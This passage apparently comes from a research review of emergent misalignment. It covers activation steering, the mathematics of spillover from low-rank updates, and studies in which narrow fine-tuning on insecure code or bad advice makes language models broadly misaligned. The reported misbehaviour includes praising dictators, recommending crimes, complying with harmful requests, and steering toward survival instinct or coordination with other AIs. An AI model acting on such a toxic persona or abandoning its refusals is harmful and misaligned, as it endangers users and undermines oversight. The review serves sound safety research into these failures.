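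The wedding example involves a topic rather than a trait, but the method, which they call activation addition, also works on sentiment. In a later revision of the paper, they used it to try to make models continue film reviews in the opposite mood. With steering, Llama-3-8B turned 67% of negative reviews positive, up from 42% without it, but its writing was somewhat less fluent.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, computed each steering vector by averaging over hundreds of pairs of prompts rather than using a single pair. The prompts in each pair asked the same two-option question and differed only in the answer letter at the end, where one letter showed a behaviour and the other its opposite. One of their seven behaviours was corrigibility, a model's willingness to let its developers change it. Llama 2 13B Chat gave the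 corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57, which rose to 0.83 when they added the vector and fell to 0.45 when they subtracted it. Steering changed sycophancy much less. The probability of a sycophantic answer, one that flatters the user's own opinion, stayed between 0.56 and 0.63 whether they added or subtracted the vector for that behaviour.

They also steered the Llama 2 7B chat model with vectors taken from the base model. The vectors worked, especially in layers 10 to 15, so pretraining must have built at least part of the mechanism they act on.

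Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, derived an honesty direction from the difference between a model's activations when told to be truthful and when told to be untruthful. Adding this one direction raised Llama 2 13B Chat's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, from 35.9% to 42.4%. The paper's best result for this model, 54.0%, is weaker evidence for a single trait because the method used computes a new vector for every input.

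Two of their other results are more relevant to how far a small change spreads. They derived a direction from statements about racial stereotypes, and subtracting it also made the model less likely to stereotype by gender and occupation. For example, when they asked for a description of a patient with sarcoidosis, the share of mentions that were of women fell from 97% to 55%. They also found that adding a direction for happiness made the model comply with all of 500 harmful requests, when it had previously complied with none. A direction for sadness had no such effect, so not every change to the activations breaks refusal.

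These papers are good evidence that language models contain directions with effects across many subjects, and that some of these directions have a recognisable character. But steering experiments show what happens when a researcher shifts a direction, not whether fine-tuning would shift it. Models also have directions for weddings, dogs and presumably thousands of other things, and fine-tuning could use any of them.

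### Two updates with the same rank and different breadth

A low-rank update doesn't have to affect many inputs, even though it can change a layer's output in only a few directions. For example, the rank-one update discussed earlier adds $b\,(a \cdot x)$ to a layer's output, so it has no effect on inputs where $a \cdot x = 0$.

Let $b$ be a fixed direction that makes the model give harmful advice, so that training only has to find $a$. Suppose the inputs contain two features, $m$ and $c$, which are perpendicular unit vectors. $m$ is present when the conversation is about medicine, and $c$ is present in every conversation.

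Say that every training input is $m + 3c$, and that training should make the update act at full strength on it, so $a \cdot (m + 3c) = 1$. Many choices of $a$ satisfy this. With $a = m$, the update acts only on medical conversations. With $a = c/3$, it acts equally on all of them. Gradient descent that starts from $a = 0$ can only add multiples of the training input, and the one multiple that works is

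$$a = \frac{m + 3c}{10}$$

because the squared length of $m + 3c$ is $1 + 9 = 10$. This is also the shortest vector that fits the data, which is called the least-norm solution. Now give the model a conversation that has nothing to do with medicine, $3c$. The product $a \cdot 3c$ is $9/10$, so the model adds 90% of the harmful direction anyway.

If the training inputs are $3m + c$ instead, the solution is $a = (3m + c)/10$. A non-medical conversation is now just $c$, so it gets only 10% of the effect.

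| Training input | Solution for $a$ | Rank of update | Length of $a$ | Effect on a non-medical input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m + 3c$ | $(m + 3c)/10$ | 1 | 0.316 | 0.9 |
| $3m + c$ | $(3m + c)/10$ | 1 | 0.316 | 0.1 |

The two updates have the same rank, size and output direction, but one spreads nine times as much as the other. Allowing a higher rank wouldn't help. Even if gradient descent could change every entry of the matrix, each step would still add a multiple of $b$ times the training input, so training would end at the same rank-one update.

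The preference for small updates does matter, though, and which update is smallest depends on how strongly the training inputs express each feature. When the training input is $m + 3c$, the purely medical solution $a = m$ has a length of 1, about three times the length of the solution training finds. That broader solution is smaller because it uses $c$, which is strong in the training data. When the input is $3m + c$, the purely medical solution $a = m/3$ has a length of 0.333, while the smallest update has a length of 0.316 and is itself nearly narrow.

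More varied training data can prevent the spread. Suppose the training set also contains ordinary conversations, $3c$, on which the update should have no effect. Then $a = m$ is the only combination of $m$ and $c$ that fits all the data, so the update no longer spreads, and it is three times as large.

Something similar happens in real models. According to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), fine-tuning on a narrow subject shifts a model's activations even on the first few tokens of random text, which looks a lot like an update that responds to $c$. When the researchers added this shift to the model's activations, the model wrote text resembling the fine-tuning data in format and general content. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the shift. The researchers suspect the shift is a form of overfitting, and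 they aren't sure that mixing in other text solves every problem.

In a real model, many things could play the part of $c$, including the format of a request. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, kept the content of a harmful dataset and changed only its format, for instance by turning bad medical advice into code. Training on the reformatted data produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. They report that data written as advice had the stronger effect, and the test questions look more like requests for advice than like programming tasks. This fits the example well, although a model may also be less able to recognise that advice is harmful when it is written as code.

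### A lower bound on spillover

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove a theorem that covers this sort of case. They fine-tune a model on a few examples and ask how much its outputs must change on some other set of inputs, which could be any inputs at all. If $\theta_0$ is the original vector of weights and $\hat\theta$ the vector after fine-tuning, they define spillover as

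$$\text{Spill} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(f_{\hat\theta}(x) - f_{\theta_0}(x))^2\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the other inputs.

The theorem is easiest to follow for a linear model, $f_\theta(x) = \theta \cdot x$. Each training example moves the weights along its input vector, so gradient descent can only change the weights by a weighted sum of the training inputs. The set of these sums is the tangent space of the fine-tuning examples. With the single training input $m + 3c$, this space is a line.

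The next step is to measure how much movement within the tangent space affects the other inputs. Moving the weights by a vector $v$ of length 1 changes the output on input $x$ by $v \cdot x$. The overlap, $\gamma$, comes from the least disruptive such movement:

$$\gamma^2 = \min_{v}\ \mathbb{E}\left[(v \cdot x)^2\right]$$

where $v$ ranges over all vectors of length 1 in the tangent space. If $\gamma$ is large, there is no way to move within the tangent space without disturbing the other inputs.

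Fine-tuning also has to move the weights some minimum distance, or it won't fit the new labels. Let $\lVert r \rVert$ be the size of the model's errors on the fine-tuning examples before training, and let $\sigma$ be the largest change in its outputs on those examples that a movement of length 1 can produce. Then the weights must move by at least $\lVert r \rVert / \sigma$. Since the whole movement lies in the tangent space,

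$$\text{Spill} \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\gamma \lVert r \rVert}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

(The paper's version of this line drops the factor of ½, which makes no difference to the argument.)

In the example, the spillover equals the bound. The initial error is 1, because the update should act at strength 1 and starts at 0, and $\sigma = \sqrt{10}$. For the training input $m + 3c$ and the other input $3c$, $\gamma^2$ is 8.1, so the bound is 0.405. The actual spillover is half of $0.9^2$, which is also 0.405. For $3m + c$ and $c$, $\gamma^2$ is 0.1, and both the bound and the actual spillover are 0.005. The weights move the same distance in both cases, but the spillover is 81 times larger in the first.

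A neural network isn't linear in its weights, so Awasthi and colleagues replace each input vector with a list of slopes, one per weight, showing how fast the output changes as that weight changes. They assume that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that these slopes hardly change, a condition called the lazy regime. Under this assumption the network behaves almost like a linear model, and they prove the same bound with an unspecified constant in place of the ½.

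So a small movement does not prevent spillover, and the proof depends on the movement being small. In the linear case, gradient descent already finds the shortest movement that fits the new labels, so a penalty on movement can shorten it further only by making the model fit those labels less closely.

To test the theorem, Awasthi and colleagues trained small models on artificial inputs from two groups, A and B. The inputs in each group lay close to a six-dimensional subspace of an 80-dimensional space, and the researchers varied how many of those six dimensions the groups shared. They then fine-tuned each model on 32 examples from A with altered labels and measured the spillover, meaning how far its outputs on B changed. With no shared dimensions, average spillover was 0.0026 in a linear model and 0.0062 in a network with one attention layer and an MLP. With all six shared, it was 0.1555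 and 0.1493. Penalising movement away from the pretrained weights greatly reduced that movement, but spillover stayed large when the overlap was large.

*The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* also reports that models can move a similar distance during narrow fine-tuning and end up with very different general abilities. Many methods meant to keep a model stable seem only to slow its movement along the same path of decline.

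Awasthi and colleagues also conclude that spillover doesn't depend on how close inputs are to the fine-tuning data, which seems less secure. In a second set of experiments, they moved the inputs in B further from the fine-tuning examples, and spillover on B grew. But they moved the inputs by making them larger, and in a linear model, doubling an input doubles any change in the output. The experiment rules out plain distance as an explanation, but not other kinds of closeness, such as the angle between two inputs' representations inside the model.

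### How much of this carries over to language models?

The theorem applies to squared loss, which gradient descent can reduce to zero at a nearby setting of the weights. Language models train on the log probability of the next token, and this loss can keep pushing scores further apart no matter how well the model already fits the data. The theorem also assumes that training stays in the lazy regime, and it doesn't show whether real fine-tuning does.

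The bound also weakens as the number of examples grows, as the paper acknowledges. The overlap is a worst case over the whole tangent space, and every new example can add a direction to that space. Suppose we add one training example to the medical case. The example consists of a feature that never appears in the other inputs, and the update should do nothing on it. The non-medical conversation $3c$ still receives 0.9 of the effect. But moving the weights along the new feature has no effect on the other inputs, so $\gamma$ drops to zero and the bound guarantees nothing. Datasets that cause emergent misalignment usually have thousands of examples, so the guarantee for them is probably very weak, though a weak lower bound isn't evidence that spillover is low.

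All the experiments used simple models, and Awasthi and colleagues say more work is needed to confirm their explanation in language models. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, provide some indirect evidence. They recorded language models' activations before and after narrow fine-tuning, on both the training prompts and the prompts they used to test for misalignment. Where the two sets of prompts occupied more similar subspaces, fine-tuning tended to shift them in more similar ways. This is a correlation, found at the last token of the prompt, and it concerns activations, whereas the theorem is about slopes with respect to the weights. Still, we would expect this result if overlap matters in large models too.

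### Spillover without a change of character

Even if the theorem holds for language models, it bounds only how much the outputs change, not what they change into. Spillover is calculated from squared changes, so a model that became kinder on half of all subjects and crueller on the other half could have the same spillover as one that became crueller on all of them.

Much of the spillover from fine-tuning doesn't change a model's character. Examples include Goat and FLoat getting better at tracking boxes after arithmetic training, and topic and format leaking into unrelated text. A model that brought up weddings in every conversation would have changed very broadly, but nobody would say it had new values. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, the changes on unrelated questions resemble each other because so many of the answers are harmful. To cause this, fine-tuning has to shift something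 that means roughly the same thing across subjects, as the steering directions for honesty and happiness seem to.

A model can also reuse an existing trait without spreading it beyond one topic. In the example, the solution $a = m$ adds the harmful direction $b$ at full strength in medical conversations and nowhere else.

Zou and colleagues built a gate of this sort by hand. Using a direction $v$ for the harmfulness of a request in Vicuna-13B, they changed each activation $R$ to

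$$R' = R + \text{sign}(R \cdot v)\, v$$

If an activation already pointed towards harmfulness, they pushed it further that way, and otherwise they pushed it in the opposite direction. They tested this gated method on a jailbreak under which the unmodified model refused only 65% of harmful requests. Adding $v$ to every activation raised the refusal rate to 78%, and the gated method raised it to 84%. The model followed 95% of harmless requests with $v$ added to every activation and 96% with the gated method. The gate's advantage is modest, but it shows that the effect of a direction can depend on the input. Models can also learn gates through ordinary training, as Jain and colleagues' synthetic models did during safety training.

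### Is a trait the cheapest way to fit narrow data?

The inference therefore depends on the claim that shifting a broad trait is the smallest change that fits narrow data. If that claim is false, a model could contain any number of broad traits, change very little, and reuse only existing mechanisms, yet still learn only to give bad medical advice.

The example with $m$ and $c$ covers only one of the claim's two parts. It assumes that training uses a direction for harmful advice in general, and addresses only when the model will apply it. But training might instead find a direction for mistakes about medicine, and applying that direction in a conversation about cars might do very little. The inference works only if using the general direction takes a smaller change than using the specific one, and applying it everywhere takes a smaller change than restricting it to certain contexts.

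The early studies hardly tested this. The closest support comes from the letter-counting experiments, in which some models fitted the narrow data by using an ability they already had as a shortcut. However, counting letters isn't a character trait, and the researchers had designed the data so that this shortcut would work.

Panickssery and colleagues came closer to a direct test, although their aim was to compare steering with fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on the same two-option questions they had used to make their steering vectors, so the model only learned to choose a letter. They then asked it open-ended questions and had GPT-4 rate how strongly each answer showed the behaviour on a scale of 1 to 10, though some averages were below 1. The table also gives scores for steering the original model without fine-tuning.

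| Behaviour | Original model | Steered | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.26 | 0.94 | 3.66 |
| Corrigibility | 2.82 | 4.70 | 6.49 |
| Hallucination | 3.28 | 3.84 | 5.12 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 1.65 | 4.38 | 3.50 |
| Survival instinct | 4.75 | 5.66 | 8.86 |
| Sycophancy | 0.58 | 1.26 | 0.00 |
| Refusal | 4.62 | 4.62 | 5.34 |

In six of the seven cases, learning to choose a letter also changed what the model wrote in its own words, which suggests that training often shifts something general. The exception was sycophancy, where the model's written answers were no more sycophantic after fine-tuning than before, and if anything less so. The steering result shows that the model had a direction that made its written answers more sycophantic. Shifting it would have been one natural way to learn from the data, but the model must have learned to choose the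 sycophantic letters in some other way.

The exception deserves little weight because the sycophancy scores started near the bottom of the scale, each score is an average over only 50 questions, and the researchers hadn't tuned their fine-tuning settings. The six successes are also limited evidence. In those cases, training the model to choose a letter carried over to writing a paragraph about the same behaviour, but the inference requires training on medicine to change what the model does on every other subject.

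## Does narrow harmful training act through traits the model already had?

In *Emergent Misalignment*, published in February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw the answer never mentioned. Afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

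In a control experiment, the model learned from the same flawed code, but the user asked for it for use in a security course. Most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared, so the code alone can't explain the effect. The effect seems to depend on whether giving the user that code was wrong.

The misbehaviour was far from universal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) points out that the model gave misaligned answers on 20% of samples for eight selected questions, but on only 6% for 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance. Later studies use different questions and different judges (usually another language model that grades each answer), so their rates can be compared only within a study. Nadaf also cites Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), who attempted a replication and found that only two of 12 open models became misaligned consistently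 across repeated runs.

Fine-tuning on bad advice tends to cause more misalignment than fine-tuning on insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and every one of these datasets had a stronger effect than insecure code. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026) compared eight models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways.

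### A direction that misaligned models share

If narrow training strengthens a general trait, models trained on different kinds of bad data should change in the same way. Soligo, Turner and colleagues tested this in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, including one with only nine rank-one LoRA adapters. They computed a misalignment direction by subtracting the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. According to Nadaf's summary, removing this direction at every layer cut misaligned answers in one model from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from two models trained on other data cut their misalignment by 90% and 78%. Directions computed separately from different models had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers.

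The adapters themselves add little along this direction. The vector that a rank-one adapter adds had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with it, and removing the direction from the adapter's output lowered misalignment only from 17% to 13%. The similarity rose to 0.42 by layer 40, so the later layers seem to move the adapter's output closer to the shared direction. This is what we would expect if a small update triggers a computation that the model already performs.

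These results have two important limits. All the models started from the same instruction-tuned model, so the changes had a lot in common from the outset. The direction also comes from models that were already misaligned, so the harmful training might have created it.

Models that share a direction don't necessarily share a mechanism. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for common attention heads in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports. They copied the output of one head at a time from each fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the activations towards that model's misalignment direction. Of 368 heads, three were in the top five for all three models. The table shows the rate of misaligned answers after they restored the original output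 of each model's top five heads, or of random heads in the same layers.

| Training data | Fine-tuned model | Top five heads restored | Random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

This is reasonable evidence for a shared mechanism, though it rests on only nine questions. Like the value fetchers in Goat, these heads may mainly pass on a change that training made in earlier layers.

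The three datasets in both studies consist of bad advice in the same question-and-answer format, and training on a different kind of data can give a different result. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on several datasets and compared the resulting directions. The average similarity was 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, but about −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction from it instead raised the rate to 15.28%. It therefore seems unlikely that every kind of harmful training strengthens the same misalignment direction, at least in this model.

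### Traits that exist before the harmful training

To show that training uses a trait the model already had, researchers need to find the trait without looking at a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues did this with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Joad and colleagues used on refusal. It learned 2.1 million features from activations on GPT-4o's pretraining text, so the harmful fine-tuning couldn't have created any of them.

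In "Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment", researchers at OpenAI ran 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had grown most. They steered the model with each one and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest of these responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them less misaligned. Its activity increased more in every misaligned model in the study than in any aligned one.

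This is better evidence for an existing trait than the shared direction is, but the method is biased towards that conclusion. A dictionary learned before fine-tuning can only show changes in features the model already had, so it would miss a new one. The ten features also don't represent a single evil character. Several respond to sarcasm or satire, and models trained on obviously wrong advice activated these features more than models trained on subtly wrong advice. When Wang and colleagues compared kinds of misbehaviour, no fine-tuned model matched the effect of any single feature.

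Reinforcement learning also produced emergent misalignment, although the only training signal was a score for each answer. A score contains very little information compared with a dataset of bad answers, which might teach a model a new character in detail. This suggests that the training selected something the model already had. Some of the resulting reasoning models referred to a "bad boy persona" in their chains of thought.

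Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the feature analysis on four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, adding one feature linked to jailbreak prompts made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Random features from the same pool had almost no effect. However, only about a fifth of the hand-picked features caused misalignment, and how much fine-tuning had strengthened a feature didn't predict how well it worked for steering. This fits poorly with the idea that harmful training acts mainly by strengthening these features.

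In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues found trait directions more directly, without any fine-tuning. They prompted a model to be, for example, evil or harmless, kept the answers that fitted the prompt, and subtracted the average activations for the harmless answers from those for the evil ones. The result is called a persona vector. Movement along such a vector during fine-tuning predicted how the model's behaviour would change, and adding or subtracting the vector changed how strongly the model showed the trait.

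Nadaf reports that negative traits tended to move together, so a vector for evil may predict evil behaviour partly by tracking a general decline rather than evil in particular. Moving along a trait vector may be the easiest way for a model to acquire the trait, but it isn't the only way. When Chen and colleagues penalised this movement during training, the model came to represent the trait along other directions.

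### Removing the trait before training, or adding it without training

Nadaf's experiments are the most complete test so far because they define the candidate trait before any harmful training, then both remove and add it. The model, again Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, first wrote answers under a neutral prompt. It then read each answer twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Since the answer was identical both times, any difference in the activations had to come from the description of the speaker.

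Nadaf did this separately for code, medicine, finance and sports. For each domain, the four strongest directions in these differences define a four-dimensional subspace of the 5,120-dimensional residual stream. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span two such subspaces, their overlap is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,\lVert U^\top V \rVert_F^2$$

This measure is 1 if the subspaces are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. For random subspaces it averages 4/5,120, or 0.00078, because four random dimensions capture that share of any vector's squared length. The average over the six pairs of domains was 0.513, or a typical angle of about 45 degrees.

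Any contrast that means the same thing in every domain would far exceed the random baseline, so an overlap 657 times above chance is less impressive than it sounds. The contrast between formal and casual style had an even higher overlap, at 0.801. The shared part of the speaker subspaces overlapped only 0.182 with the shared part of the style subspaces, which is more informative. The model seems to represent a reckless speaker in partly the same way across subjects, and mostly separately from style.

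Throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, Nadaf held the subspace out by subtracting, at several layers, the part of each activation that lay in it. The table gives the results, including those for random subspaces or vectors.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | With a random subspace or vector |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful fine-tuning | 27.7% | – |
| Subspace held out during fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% |
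| Subspace injected into the original model | up to 45.4% | none |
| Subspace removed only after fine-tuning | 36% fewer | 1.6% more |

The fall from 27.7% to zero has a serious confound. The model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained on, with its score for this falling from 0.902 to zero. If the model never learned the narrow behaviour, it had nothing to generalise, so this experiment can't show whether the generalisation itself depends on the subspace. Nadaf acknowledges this, and adds that the intervention may have removed the model's capacity to represent a bad character at all. The random subspace is also a weak control, because it may carry much less of the model's normal activity than the subspace being tested.

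An experiment with a different method avoids some of this problem. According to Nadaf, Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, removed a misalignment direction throughout LoRA training on insecure code. Misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction left it at 4.4%. These rates are low, but the method reduced broad misalignment while the model still learned to write insecure code.

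When Nadaf injected the subspace into the original model without fine-tuning it, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.3% to 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% as the injection got stronger, and at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. This shows that the model already contained everything needed for broad misalignment, but fine-tuning may produce misalignment through a different mechanism.

The best evidence on this question is the last row of the table, where the model had already learned the bad behaviour and removing the subspace reduced misalignment by about a third (95% interval 17% to 52%). The remaining misalignment may depend on other mechanisms, or the intervention may have been too weak to remove all of the subspace's influence. All of these results come from one model with 14 billion weights, trained with LoRA.

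### Does the trait come from pretraining?

Nadaf started from an instruction-tuned model, so the subspace could have come from training the model as an assistant. The subspace overlapped with a direction for being an assistant (average cosine similarity 0.565). Removing the shared part before repeating the main experiment didn't change the result, but that doesn't show where the subspace came from.

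Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for persona vectors in 17 checkpoints from OLMo-3-7B's pretraining. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers replaced the usual prompts with descriptions of a character, such as a man called Alex who intends to cause harm. They extracted working vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining. Before then, the model couldn't write well enough for the method to work, so the traits may have formed earlier.

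Vectors from early pretraining also steered the finished assistant, though the earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their counterparts from the end of pretraining. The traits also developed at different rates. The vector for evil was close to full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour still barely worked at the end of pretraining. These results are good evidence that pretraining builds such traits, but the study included no harmful fine-tuning, so it can't show that emergent misalignment uses them.

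Drake and Eberstadt came closer to answering this by extracting a misalignment direction from one fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B and adding it to another version that shared only pretraining with it. For example, they took a direction from a fine-tuned instruct model and added it to the raw base model. Across three training runs, an average of 2.83% of the answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same length. The recipient models had never undergone harmful fine-tuning, so they must have already had the mechanism that turned the direction into misbehaviour. In the raw base model, that mechanism can only have come from pretraining.

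The effect is small, and a fourth training run produced too few misaligned answers to compute a direction. On 20 new questions, the base model gave misaligned answers 6.3% of the time with the transplanted direction, 3.4% with a random one and 3.8% with neither. The direction had no measured effect in the original instruct model, where none of 800 answers was misaligned. A persona vector built with Chen and colleagues' method, without using a misaligned model, raised that model's rate to 11.5%. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that their direction contained parts specific to the fine-tuned model it came from.

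They also found that the directions for different harmful datasets overlapped only partly. After they corrected for activations varying much more in some directions than in others, the closest pair, code and medical advice, had a similarity of 0.27, and the other five pairs were at 0.12 or below. Li and colleagues, who used a different model and did not make this correction, had found almost no similarity between code and medical advice. Both results suggest several related traits rather than one.

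Vetter and colleagues looked for the kind of text that might teach a model these traits. They ran a million web documents through their models and collected those that most strongly activated the misalignment features. Many were about villains, domination or harmful behaviour. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents didn't reliably cause coherent misalignment, even when the researchers turned them into answers to prompts. But training on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents produced it in up to 10.4% of the model's answers. The researchers couldn't tell whether the format or the machine-written style made the difference. One of their interpretations is that harmful fine-tuning attaches a persona the model already has to the role of the assistant, rather than teaching it a new one.

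As with refusal, a trait in a recent base model may come partly from chatbot text in its pretraining data. Drake and Eberstadt also raise this caveat.

### Is it just the loss of safety training?

A simpler explanation is that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's safety training, and its original behaviour returns. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argued for this by comparing three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the instruct model, and the instruct model after training on insecure code. In one example, the base model and the model trained on insecure code gave similar probabilities to a harmful answer beginning "I wish I could kill humans who are dangerous to me", while the instruct model gave it a much lower probability.

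Drake and Eberstadt's base model gave almost no misaligned answers before fine-tuning, so a return to base-model behavior wouldn't explain much of the misalignment seen after harmful training. The model had no safety training to lose, yet 28.5% of its answers were misaligned after LoRA fine-tuning on bad medical advice, compared with 0.4% after good medical advice. Wang and colleagues found about as much emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests as in the standard version.

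Drake and Eberstadt also measured both kinds of change in the same models. One direction ran from the base model to the instruct model, and the other was their misalignment direction. The two were nearly perpendicular. Fine-tuning the instruct model on code moved it back towards the base model by about the same amount whether the code was secure or insecure, with cosine similarities of −0.75 to −0.80. With LoRA, only insecure code moved it along the misalignment direction. (Full fine-tuning on the same data behaved differently and caused almost no broad misalignment.)

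Losing safety training may still contribute to misalignment. In Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, models without safety training became more misaligned than models with it. Vetter and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning also weakened features for refusal and for being an assistant. Strengthening one of these features in a misaligned Llama model lowered its misalignment rate from 22.9% to 1.7%. So harmful training may both strengthen a bad character and weaken the assistant character, but losing safety training isn't enough by itself to cause the misalignment.

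### A belief about the speaker, or a side effect?

In the other explanations, harmful training affects something general in the model, but the explanations differ on why. Nadaf favours what the paper calls the inference account. A language model learns to predict text by many kinds of authors, and tracking what kind of author is writing helps it do so. Thousands of harmful answers are evidence about the author, so they change the model's estimate, which it uses for every subject.

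A made-up calculation shows how this would explain the educational control. Suppose the model starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the speaker is malicious, and a malicious speaker is three times as likely as a decent one to answer an ordinary request with flawed code. Five such answers multiply the odds by $3^5 = 243$, raising them to about 2.5 to 1. If the user asks for flawed code to teach a class, a decent speaker is as likely as a malicious one to provide it, so the odds stay at 1 to 99. Gradient descent doesn't literally do this calculation, but it can easily lower the loss by shifting a trait that makes all the training answers more likely. Wang and colleagues give much the same explanation of why harmful training strengthens personas.

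On the accumulation account, narrow training has broad effects because it changes whatever weights help with the task, and some of those weights also affect other behaviour. Nadaf tried to separate the two accounts by spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four domains. If the broad effects come from an inference about the speaker, bad advice on four subjects should be stronger evidence than the same amount on one. If side effects simply add up, the mixture should have no more effect than its parts combined.

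The mixture raised the log probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 units more than a merger of four separately trained adapters did. But when Nadaf measured the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones, the mixture was 9.2 units lower than the merger. The rate of misaligned answers was 26.9% for the mixture and averaged 15.4% for single domains, but the difference wasn't statistically reliable. A mixture of harmless data also raised the log probability of misaligned answers by 115 units, nearly as much as the 128 units for the harmful mixture. Much of fine-tuning's effect on these probabilities therefore has nothing to do with harm, as the accumulation account would suggest.

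In his other test of this kind, Nadaf stopped certain weight matrices from learning to write into the speaker subspace. Misalignment barely changed, at 26.6% compared with 26.7%. The subspace could still matter, because a model can learn to reach it indirectly, by writing something else that its existing layers convert into a signal there. The rank-one adapters in Soligo and colleagues' study seem to have worked this way.

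Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues offer a geometric explanation in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026). Models represent far more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be perpendicular. If two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.3, pushing an activation by one unit along the first also moves it by 0.3 along the second. Training that strengthens a feature for insecure code would then partly strengthen any toxic features that lie close to it. Minegishi and colleagues found that datasets whose features lay closer to toxic ones were more likely to cause emergent misalignment. This is a correlation, and Nadaf notes that they never measured the gradients that are supposed to spill over from one feature to another.

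Li and colleagues' results also suggest that closeness to the training data matters. After training on insecure code, models misbehaved less on questions whose activations lay further from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75. When the researchers instead told the original models to be evil, the average correlation was only −0.08. They conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a general evil persona. But the correlations under prompting ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across the four models, and in Olmo the prompted persona showed the same pattern as fine-tuning. A persona that fine-tuning switches on more strongly in some contexts than in others would also produce a negative correlation, so the result counts against a uniform change of character but not against the use of an existing trait.

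Closeness and belief about the speaker may be compatible explanations. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that features lie close together because they occurred together in the pretraining data, and a careless or malicious author is one reason they would occur together. The educational control is the best way to tell the two apart, because it changes what the code implies about the speaker without changing the code. But its result didn't reproduce in Nadaf's model, where 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

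## Is the low rank of the update what makes the effect broad?

Most of the misaligned models described so far came from LoRA training, so the breadth of their misbehaviour might come from the method rather than the harmful data. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, set out this hypothesis for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. LoRA leaves little room to build new features for a task such as writing insecure code, but it can more easily strengthen a high-level feature the model already has, such as a malicious persona that prefers insecure code. Cundy calls this "method-acting". The model takes on a character who would write such code, instead of learning only the skill.

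If low rank causes the breadth, removing the limit on rank should make the misbehaviour narrower. It should also be very hard to train a low-rank update that makes the model misbehave on only one subject. Researchers have tested both predictions.

### A peak at intermediate rank

Cundy expected misalignment to be highest at intermediate ranks. At very low ranks the model would learn too little, and at very high ranks LoRA would resemble full fine-tuning and have room to learn the narrow skill. The prediction about low ranks doesn't follow easily from the hypothesis, because strengthening an existing persona should take very few directions. Soligo, Turner and colleagues had already produced a misaligned model with only nine rank-one adapters.

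To test the prediction, Cundy fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three random seeds per rank. The loss on held-out insecure code fell steadily as the rank rose. Average misalignment started low, peaked at a rank of about 50 and then fell.

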